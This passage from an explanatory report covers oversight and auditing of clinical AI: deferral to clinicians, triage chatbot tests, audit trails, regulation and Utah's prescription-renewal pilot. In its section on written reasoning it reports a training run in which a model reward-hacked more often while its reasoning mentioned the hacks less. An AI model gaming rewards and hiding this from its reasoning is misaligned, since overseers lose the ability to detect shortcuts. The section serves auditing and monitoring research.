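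The cases without AI always came first, which is a weakness of the design because some of the rise in missed treatments could reflect tiredness or haste later in the survey. Missed treatments did not rise for conditions where the AI was right, which counts against this explanation, but correct predictions could have hidden the effect. The comparison between the two randomized groups doesn't have this problem, and it shows no reduction in missed treatments from withholding.

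Experience with decision-support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

For most deferred cases, a reasonable compromise would be to have the clinician record a decision before opening the model's answer. This takes extra time, and none of these trials tested it. Dangerous possibilities should be an exception. If the woman had reported black stools, the note would have to start with possible bleeding, because that is the reason for the urgency. In her actual case, the system has no current creatinine value, so a suggested dose would add little and could anchor Dr Lee's judgment.

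### Systems designed around a clinician

Vedadi and colleagues at Google built g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text and defers every case to a physician, who gives all individual advice. One AI agent takes the history, asks questions to test its candidate diagnoses, and summarises the conversation for the patient to correct. A second agent checks each reply and removes any diagnosis or recommendation meant for that patient. A third writes a SOAP note and a draft message to the patient. The physician reads these next to the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

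The researchers tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. One comparison group consisted of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the other of primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice. Both groups worked under the same ban on giving advice as g-AMIE, which did better than either at taking histories, summarising cases, and proposing diagnoses and plans. Physicians also reviewed its work in less time than full consultations took in earlier research.

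Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who don't normally take a history without giving advice. The design also gives the physician a finished assessment and plan, which creates a risk of automation bias. In one output reproduced in the paper, the note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, and a physician who mainly checked what was on the page could easily miss the omission. Because the review happens later, a patient with an emergency needs a faster route than the ordinary queue.

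With AI Consult, the clinician makes the decisions and the AI checks them. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, built it into its electronic records. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), GPT-4o reviews the record whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and returns one of three colours. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although they can still keep their decision.

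Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters. Because the raters judged written records, a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was.

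A later randomized trial therefore measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which Agweyu and colleagues published in June 2026, enrolled 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers. Clinical officers deliver most primary care in Kenya after three years of training and a one-year internship. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that notes and recommendations improved.

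The trial doesn't rule out a benefit to patients. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 13%, matching the earlier fall in treatment errors, the rate would drop only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. According to epocrates, detecting a modest gain in this setting would take more than 100,000 patients. Rare cases can also matter a great deal. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a child's heart problem she would otherwise have missed. Still, the trial is a good reason not to assume that fewer recorded errors will mean healthier patients.

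### Emergencies that a chatbot did not escalate

A consumer chatbot usually has no clinician to send a case to, so it can only tell the user how urgently to get care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, in January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They prompted it to answer with one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor within weeks, C for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for the emergency department now.

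The most widely reported result was that the chatbot underrated 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). All 64 responses concerned just two conditions. The supplement also reports four more obvious emergencies.

| Emergency | Responses | Underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 16 | 5 |
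| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Over all six conditions, the rate is 17%. The chatbot did well on unmistakable emergencies and badly on asthma, where the danger lay in how the attack might develop. Better diagnosis would not fix every error, because the chatbot sometimes recognised the illness and still chose the wrong urgency. In one response it identified early or mild ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the patient was alert and could sip fluids. The chatbot also sent 65% of mild cases to a doctor when the patient could have stayed at home, so making it more cautious in every case would lead to even more unnecessary referrals.

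Its suicide-crisis banner appeared inconsistently. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of a message from a person who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, but in none after the researchers added vital signs and laboratory values to the same case.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompt did tell the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

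In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompt, the models underrated the urgency of 17% of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. They underrated 50% when the cases were rewritten as a patient might write them and the models could answer freely, and 21% when the models received the same patient-style messages but had to answer with a letter.

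Every underrated free-text answer was scored as a C. In these answers, the model typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high or if the patient couldn't check. A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe, and did not agree that the asthma case required the emergency department. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general.

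OpenAI's objection is partly right, but the retest doesn't show that the advice works. In 60% of the free-text answers, the next step depended on something the patient had to check or report. A patient who feels too ill to test their ketones, or who misreads the result, may never send a second message. In a complete escalation, a named clinician would already have the case, and someone would follow up if the patient stopped replying. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing models in conversations with scripted patient replies, which would at least show whether the models use the answers to their questions.

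### Too many escalations

Escalating more often also has drawbacks, including some for patients. In 2020, Beede and colleagues described the use of a Google system in 11 Thai clinics, where nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes. The system checked the photographs for eye disease and rejected any that were not clear enough. It rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months, partly because many clinics had no properly darkened room. The procedure was to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. For some patients, this meant a long journey and a day without pay.

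The model correctly rejected blurred photographs, but it was a mistake to refer every patient whose photograph was rejected, because some only needed another one taken in a darker room.

False alarms also burden clinicians. In the Cortico test described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 raised a false alarm on 27.7% of benign cases. Suppose a service with the same error rates received 1,000 messages, ten of them serious. It would send about 10 real alerts and 274 false ones, so only one alert in 29 would be real. A nurse who worked through them would soon expect each new alert to be false. This is alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because there are so many.

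Penda ran into this problem while developing AI Consult. In early tests, the tool gave red warnings for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians there did not routinely fill, so the team relaxed the threshold. A software fault made the problem worse: acknowledging one red warning could trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing. Penda reserved interruptions for serious problems and added clear examples of each colour to the prompt. Even so, 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool produced a red warning at the start of the study, falling to 35% by the end.

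Clinicians also ignored warnings for reasons other than false alarms. Penda measured the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check was still red. The tool also ran silently on the records of clinicians who could not see the warnings, so Penda could compare the two groups. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings, although Penda judged the warnings to be generally good. Managers then coached clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues', and the rate fell substantially.

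This measure could also encourage automation bias. A clinician can lower their rate by changing a decision until the warning clears, even if the warning was wrong. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but the errors that Qazi and colleagues planted show how readily physicians can follow bad advice. A clinic that tracks ignored warnings should therefore also review a sample of the warnings clinicians followed.

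## Records and audits

A clinic must keep records to be able to review the warnings its clinicians followed or the cases its system never passed on to them. An audit trail is a stored record from which an outsider can reconstruct what data the system received, what it did and what it passed on to clinicians. A system is auditable if its audit trail is complete enough for an outsider to do this.

Auditability differs from explainability, which is how well people can understand why a model produced an output. A risk score that adds up five weighted numbers is easy to explain, but if the hospital keeps no copy of the inputs, nobody can check last month's scores. A hospital can store all of a large language model's inputs and outputs, even though the model is hard to explain. Transparency concerns what the developer discloses about the system in general, such as its training data and known weaknesses.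 Monitoring tracks overall figures over time, such as the share of cases escalated each week. These figures can show that something changed in March but not what happened to a particular patient.

### The record for one renewal

The table continues the apixaban case with made-up entries, starting from the patient's message on Monday morning.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Her message (09:00) and her answers to the service's questions (09:10); age 74; atrial fibrillation; creatinine 1.1 mg/dL, fourteen months old |
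| Versions | Model 4.1, prompt 23, rule set 12 |
| Retrieved documents | Dosing and interaction passages from the apixaban label, with its revision date; pharmacy record; a search for newer creatinine results, which found none |
| Confidence score | 0.97 that renewal is appropriate |
| Threshold | 0.95, approved by the medical director on 1 September |
| Checks run | Identity: passed. Drug in scope: passed. Bleeding signs: none reported. Kidney test within a year: failed. Interacting medicines: failed (ibuprofen) |
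| Action taken | Escalated at 09:12; patient told to keep taking apixaban and when to get emergency care |
| Recipient | Dr Lee, with a deadline of Tuesday 12:00 |
| Response time | 4 hours 40 minutes (decision at 13:52) |
| Clinician's decision | Renew 5 mg twice a day for 30 days; kidney test on Tuesday; replace ibuprofen with paracetamol |
| Outcome | Tablets collected on Wednesday; creatinine 1.2 mg/dL; no bleeding or clot reported after 30 days |

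The confidence score was above the threshold, so the service would have renewed the prescription if the fixed checks had not stopped it. Without the score, the threshold and the checks in the same record, an auditor could not tell which of them had determined the outcome, and a developer might later remove a check that seemed redundant.

The record has to preserve the information the system had when it made its decision. If a later creatinine result overwrote the old one, an auditor would find a recent, normal test and conclude that the system had escalated for no reason. The system should also store the passages it used from documents such as drug labels, because a manufacturer may revise a label and a link would then lead to different text. It should log searches that found nothing, so that an auditor can tell whether the patient had no recent kidney test or the system didn't look for one.

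The last three rows are the hardest to fill because their data comes from other software, such as the clinician's inbox, the pharmacy's system and the hospital's records. They are the only rows that show whether the escalation helped her.

### A billing system that records its grounds

A design for checking medical bills shows how a system can build such a record as it works. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, wanted a reviewer to be able to trace every outcome to the rules and evidence behind it. The system receives a treatment date, the clinician's notes and a list of billed services, and works in five steps:

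1. It finds the version of the fee catalogue that was valid on the treatment date. If there isn't exactly one, it stops without calling the language model.
2. Fixed rules check that each billing code exists, that its total count is within the maximum, and that no two codes exclude each other.
3. For each service with a valid code, a language model reads the notes and the catalogue's documentation requirements. It returns one of three verdicts (supported, contradicted or missing required information), with quotations from the notes or a list of what is missing.
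4. A program checks that the quotations appear word for word in the notes. If a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" has no genuine quotation, the program replaces it with "decision basis incomplete".
5. A fixed order of priority turns the findings into one outcome for the whole bill. Any contradiction or broken rule makes it "not supported". Failing that, any unusable check makes it "not evaluable", and any missing detail makes it "insufficient documentation". The system approves a bill only if every check has passed.

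This design fails closed, so a missing rule, a missing quotation or a failed model call can never lead to approval. The system also stores the model's original verdict next to the final one, so an auditor can see where the program overrode the model.

The record needs a date for every rule because the catalogue's rules change between versions. The 2024 version allows two blood draws per bill and the 2025 version allows three. A bill for three draws is therefore wrong in November 2024 but right in October 2025, and an auditor with only the current catalogue would wrongly accept the earlier bill.

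Hölter and colleagues tested the design on 36 short made-up cases, 27 of which the system should not have approved. Approving the bill in any of those 27 counted as a false approval. They compared the design with a single prompt that gave the same model the whole catalogue and asked for a verdict.

| Model | Correct outcomes, full system | Correct outcomes, single prompt | False approvals, full system | False approvals, single prompt |
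|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The design did not make the models more accurate. Across all four models, the full system got 111 of 144 outcomes right, while the single prompt got 118. False approvals fell from 16 with the single prompt to 6 with the full system, but nearly all of that drop came from MedGemma, and the best single-prompt result already had no false approvals.

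The quotation check did little good in this test. It overturned 21 verdicts across the full system and a variant without the documentation requirements, and 19 of those verdicts had been right. In one case, the notes included an explicit statement that the doctor had not done the billed examination. Gemma correctly returned "contradicted" but supplied no quotation, so the bill became "not evaluable" instead of "not supported". The check is also easy to pass, because it accepts a single-letter quotation and doesn't test whether the quoted text is relevant.

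Listing the required details in the prompt was more useful. Fourteen services lacked a detail that the catalogue required. When the prompt included the requirements, the number of these services identified rose from 7 to 13 for Gemma, from 0 to 5 for MedGemma, from 11 to 14 for Qwen3 14B and from 11 to 12 for Qwen3 4B. This supports the fixed list of questions suggested earlier for a renewal service, although Gemma and Qwen3 4B had a higher share of correct outcomes without the requirements.

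The strongest argument for the design is that its outcomes are consistent with its findings. One bill included a code that isn't in the catalogue. With the single prompt, Qwen3 14B recorded that no rule applied to the code but still approved the bill. The full system can't contradict its findings this way, because a program derives the outcome from them.

Some of this carries over to a renewal service, which could use fixed rules to check the date of the last kidney test and a model to judge whether a patient's message describes bleeding. But a billing check determines whether existing notes support a past service, so the notes are all the evidence it needs, and it is reasonable to reject a charge for an infusion they don't mention. A renewal service can't assume the record is complete, because a patient may be taking ibuprofen that her record doesn't mention.

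Unlike the billing system, a clinical system needs a recipient and a deadline for each case it hands over, because delay can harm the patient. It would also need a different order of priority, with signs of an emergency first. Clinical sources can also conflict, whereas a fee catalogue has only one valid version on any date. For example, two respected sources on apixaban disagree about the dose in severe kidney disease.

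The test was small. Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases, two of the researchers edited them, and each model ran once. No billing reviewer used the records, so the study doesn't show that they make an audit faster or more accurate.

### Sampling the cases a system answered

Many services would start an audit with the escalated cases because a clinician has already read them. These cases can show whether the system escalates too often, but they contain none of the errors the system made on its own. In the earlier example of a model that answered 600 cases and deferred 400, a review of every deferred case would find the 88 that the model would have got wrong, but would miss all 12 errors that reached patients.

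Reviewers therefore need a fairly large random sample of answered cases. If 2% of answers are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including at least one wrong answer, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance.

In *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, a review of methods for hospital imaging departments, Lundström and Lindvall (2022) note that spot checks can also favour the types of case where errors are more likely. Auditors then find more errors for the same effort, but they have to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the overall error rate. Suppose a service answered 7,000 routine renewals and 1,000 for anticoagulants, and reviewers checked 200 of each. They found one error among the routine cases (0.5%) and six among the anticoagulants (3%). The raw rate is 7 in 400, or 1.75%, but weighting each group by its size gives an estimate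 of about 0.8% for the whole service. The audit trail should therefore include each case's chance of selection.

Reviewers should decide what they would have done before they see the AI's answer, because automation bias can affect auditors as well as treating clinicians. Answered and escalated cases can be mixed, unlabelled, so that reviewers don't assume the answered ones are easy. Two clinicians should read each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements. In the VeriFact study, clinicians seldom agreed on which statements a record failed to support, so a single reviewer's verdict would be an unreliable reference.

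Even a blinded reviewer can miss that a patient takes supermarket ibuprofen. If the service never asked about it, it isn't in the stored record, and a careful clinician who reads only that record would also renew the prescription. To find such errors, auditors have to collect new information, for example by phoning some of the sampled patients to ask what they take, or by checking hospital admissions for bleeding. Phoning patients is probably better for a small service, which would see too few serious bleeds to learn much from admissions.

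Auditors can also use clinicians' routine corrections, which take less work to collect. Lundström and Lindvall recommend logging each time a clinician adjusts or discards the AI's result. A sudden rise in these corrections can mean that the patients or equipment have changed, and differences between clinicians can reveal a need for training. A low rate is harder to interpret, because clinicians may be accepting correct results or may have stopped checking.

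### Patient groups, thresholds and updates

An audit should report coverage, selective risk and waiting times for each patient group as well as overall, because a group can have the same error rate as others and still wait longer, as described earlier.

Small groups make these comparisons uncertain. Two errors among 200 sampled patients give an error rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. An auditor who compares many groups will also find some differences by chance, so they should take a larger sample from any group with a worrying result before anyone changes the system.

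Staff may change a threshold, for instance by lowering it a little each time the queue grows. Each change looks harmless, but together they could lead to an error rate that nobody approved. The record should therefore show who changed the threshold, when, and which labelled cases supported the change. A threshold's effect can also change while its value stays the same, as when the liver-tumour model kept 41% of scans at a threshold meant to keep 70%.

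Lundström and Lindvall compare two automatic ways to detect such changes. One monitors the inputs for shifts, such as a change in image quality after a scanner update, but many of these shifts don't affect the model. The other monitors the outputs. A changed pattern of answers is a clearer warning, but errors can rise without changing the pattern. Neither method would detect a new guideline that made last year's correct answers wrong, because the inputs and outputs would look the same as before. Reviewers could detect it by checking a fresh sample against current guidance.

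Before an update, the developer can replay stored cases through the new version and compare its actions with the old ones. Suppose that, of 5,000 stored requests, the new version escalates 60 that the old one answered and answers 90 that the old one escalated. Coverage rises by only 0.6 percentage points, even though 150 decisions changed. Clinicians should review the 90 first, because the new version would no longer send those requests to a clinician, who might catch an error.

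Replaying past cases through a new version depends on the audit trail, because the new version needs the inputs and documents as they were on the day. Language models' outputs can also vary between runs, so the developer should rerun the old version to see how many decisions change without an update. If a supplier has withdrawn the old model, the developer can compare the new version only with the stored outputs. Replay works poorly for conversations, because a new version may ask a question that the patient never answered.

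### The medical algorithmic audit

Sampling and replay are parts of an audit, but someone also has to decide what to look for. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted a general method for auditing AI to medicine. It has five stages:

- Scoping defines what the system is for, what benefit it should bring and which events should never happen.
- Mapping traces the system's place in patient care and lists the ways it could fail.
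- Artifact collection gathers the model or access to it, its data, descriptions of both and earlier test results.
- Testing examines known errors, compares groups of patients and tries inputs designed to cause failures.
- Reflection decides whether to keep, change, restrict or withdraw the system, and sets a date for the next audit.

The main example is a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays, with an overall error rate of 2.5%. The auditor looked through the errors and found that hips with abnormal bones or joints, as in Paget's disease, were unusually common among them. Nobody had labelled these hips in advance, so the auditor labelled them all and found that the system was wrong on 50%. A comparison by age and sex, which most studies report, could easily have missed this. The example is a good argument for having a clinician read individual errors before choosing which groups to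 compare.

During mapping, the auditors score each possible failure for severity and frequency, and sometimes for how easily staff would notice it. The combined score only ranks the risks. In a renewal service, a missed sign of bleeding might score 4 for severity and 1 for frequency, and a late reply 3 for both. If the auditors multiply the scores, the late reply gets 9 and the missed bleeding gets 4, so the late reply ranks higher. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such numbers as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk. In this example, the auditors would be wrong to ignore the missed bleeding just because it ranked second.

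They also describe hard-stop thresholds, minimum performance levels fixed in advance. If the system falls below one, the hospital removes it from use immediately. This avoids a long argument while errors continue. In a renewal service, however, switching off the software would leave patients without tablets, so a hard stop should send every request to clinicians. The service would need enough staff on call to handle them.

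Auditors rarely get access to a commercial model's code. Liu and colleagues argue that auditors can get most of the benefit of that access by running their own cases through the model and examining the outputs, which a supplier can allow without revealing trade secrets. The paper leaves open who should lead the audit, but favours developers and hospitals doing it together. That makes sense for finding faults, since each has information the other lacks. But both may want a favourable result, so for higher-stakes uses a third party should at least choose the sample of cases.

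### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is weak evidence of why a model acted, because it may not describe what produced the answer, and training can make it a less accurate account of that process.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process,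 mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacking less.

An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have missed one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. They would also have thought that the model was improving, because it mentioned hacking less. This was one small run on a general model. Stored reasoning is still worth reading, because it revealed most of the hacks even at the end. Any shortcut it mentions is a good lead, but the auditor can't rule out shortcuts that it doesn't mention.

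The text "kidney function reviewed" in a clinical record shouldn't count as proof of a review. The log of database searches shows whether the service fetched a creatinine result. To find out whether the result affected the decision, the auditor can replay the case with the test missing, then with a very high value. If the service renews the same dose each time, kidney function played no part in the decision, even if the service cited it in its reasoning.

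### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most direct legal duties on records for high-risk AI systems, which include most AI that needs outside certification as a medical device. In the Act, the developer is the "provider" and the hospital or other organisation that uses the system is the "deployer".

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
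| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risks and to monitoring |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people with authority to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

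These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all four articles, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI built into regulated products, the duties will start on 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, lists medical devices among these products. The Act places emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses instead. For those, the duties start on 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

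The 2028 date may not be final. MedTech Europe, an industry body, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the law on medical devices, but that the Council's preference for parallel duties prevailed. A separate proposal to revise device law would exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements unless a later act restored them, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

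Even once it applies, Article 12 will require much less than the apixaban record contains. The Act specifies log entries only for certain biometric identification systems. It does not explicitly require a medical system to log its confidence score, its threshold or the patient's outcome, so a hospital that wants these has to require them in its contract with the supplier.

In the United States, a 2016 federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A renewal service that deals directly with patients does not meet the first condition. The FDA's guidance explains how the agency interprets these conditions, but it does not bind companies.

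Manufacturers of regulated devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device, which can then be made without a new application. The agency's guidance recommends that the plan describe each change, how the manufacturer will test it, and its likely effects. That testing could include replaying stored cases. Draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends reporting results by patient group and encourages plans for monitoring performance after release.

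State laws on clinician review are binding but narrow. California allows only a licensed clinician to deny insurance coverage on the grounds that care is not medically necessary. Another California law requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed provider has reviewed them. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, and Illinois bars therapists from using AI-written treatment plans that they have not reviewed and approved. To prove compliance, a clinic would need to record who reviewed each output and when. Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets its own reporting terms.

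In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require makers of medical devices to collect safety data after release and report serious incidents. In England, two mandatory standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it, require a hazard log and a written safety case under the supervision of a qualified clinician. None of these rules is specific to AI. A hazard log lists what could go wrong with a product, so it can't replace a record of what happened to each patient.

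### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A complete audit trail is also a second copy of sensitive medical information. It contains the patient's own words, which may mention relatives, alcohol or money, and more people may have access to it than to the medical record, including auditors, engineers and the supplier. European data-protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. US federal health-privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data, which makes misuse easier to detect but adds another log.

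Deleting all records after the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period would protect privacy but weaken audits. An auditor might need a year or more of cases to compare small groups of patients, and replaying a case requires its full inputs. Removing names protects privacy only a little, because a few dates and diagnoses can identify a patient.

A reasonable compromise is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The service could keep versions, scores, checks, actions and response times for years, with a code in place of the patient's name. Once the period for complaints has passed, it could delete most full conversations and keep a random sample for replay that only auditors can access. Running the model inside the hospital, as Hölter and colleagues propose for billing, would also keep the text from an outside supplier.

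The audit sample has to be random from the start. If the service keeps full records only for escalated cases, it will have deleted the evidence of the system's confident errors before anyone looks for them.

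## Staged autonomy: prescription renewals in Utah

Staged autonomy means reducing human review step by step as evidence of safety accumulates. Doctors might start by checking every decision before it takes effect, then check decisions afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Doctronic's renewal service in Utah follows this plan.

Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025 and announced the service on 6 January 2026. For 12 months, Utah's licensing division will not penalise Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, or a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on them. Patients keep their right to sue. These waivers cover only state rules, but the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

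Utah accepted the proposal on thin evidence. Doctronic had compared its software with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations, where the top diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), company scientists wrote the study, nobody had independently reviewed it, and it was the only publication on the technology. The study also tested the diagnosis of new complaints, whereas a renewal depends more on noticing side effects, interactions and overdue tests. Eric Bressman, an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, told the newspaper that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. His criticism seems right, although the first phase of the pilot collects such data while doctors check every decision.

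### From request to pharmacy

The agreement sets out the workflow:

1. The patient creates an account, and an outside company verifies their identity. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) adds that patients upload an ID and a selfie and pay a $4 fee.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a network that shares pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription.
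4. It asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, new illnesses, laboratory tests, and other medicines and supplements.
5. It sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy, or escalates the request to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The question about other medicines is the service's best chance of finding out about the 74-year-old woman's supermarket ibuprofen.

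Three parties can trigger an escalation.

| Who triggers it | When |
|---|---|
| The software | It finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, conflicting information, signs of a complication from the medicine, or a case more complex than a preset threshold allows |
| The patient | At any point, on request |
| The pharmacist | Whenever a renewal raises a clinical concern |

The agreement gives no value for the complexity threshold, so an outsider can't tell how complicated a case has to be before a doctor sees it. The service does have to label its renewals as coming from an AI system, so pharmacists know which ones to look at closely.

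The software is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. Doctronic left out controlled substances and all injectable drugs. Patients can have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician, but the agreement doesn't give the number.

The doctor who wrote the original prescription may never hear about the renewal. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although it sends renewal data to Surescripts, where a connected records system can retrieve it.

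### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the service has acted on it |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

The state has since changed the rule for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, because under the original rule the service could have qualified to renew anticoagulants without prior review on the basis of 250 patients who mostly took blood-pressure tablets.

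The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves phase one. Group results can still obscure differences between drugs. The class that contains apixaban also includes rivaroxaban, clopidogrel, ticagrelor and aspirin, so apixaban could advance based mostly on reviews of clopidogrel prescriptions.

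Phase two is less clear. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, which conflicts with the agreement. The state's list of contract changes doesn't mention a 10% check. The difference is large, since checking 10% of 1,000 patients' cases would leave 900 decisions unread.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state released a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The table applies the sheet's percentages to 1,000 requests, using the figures reported by Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

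| Outcome | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| First reviewer agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| First or second reviewer agreed | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
| AI escalated | 28% | 280 |
| Reviewer found the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Reviewer found it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

Neither report gives the number of requests, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, so the percentages are hard to interpret. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be about 84% to 96% if it came from 100 recommendations, and about 89% to 93% if it came from 1,000.

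The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had asked for more information, such as laboratory results. The second review could therefore only raise the agreement rate. If second reviewers had also read the 655 agreed cases and objected to 5% of them, another 33 renewals would have been in dispute. The 91% figure is the fairer measure of agreement, though a request for more information doesn't prove that the AI was wrong.

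The reviewers were all Doctronic's own physicians, who may have had an interest in a good result. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, which may have been missing something important. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, encouragingly reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The state has started an independent evaluation, which would be more informative if the evaluators also contacted patients.

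Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If every overly cautious escalation became a renewal, the AI would recommend renewal for about 81% of requests instead of 72%. The state's AI office welcomed the caution and said it was in no rush to reduce it. This is sensible, because reviews done before retuning would provide little evidence of how well the retuned system handled the cases it no longer escalated.

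About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Doctors were authorising every prescription at that time, so the lack of reported incidents reflects the safety of the software and the doctors together.

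### What a clean record can show

Suppose doctors review n independent cases and find no serious errors. The 95% upper limit on the true error rate is the rate p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

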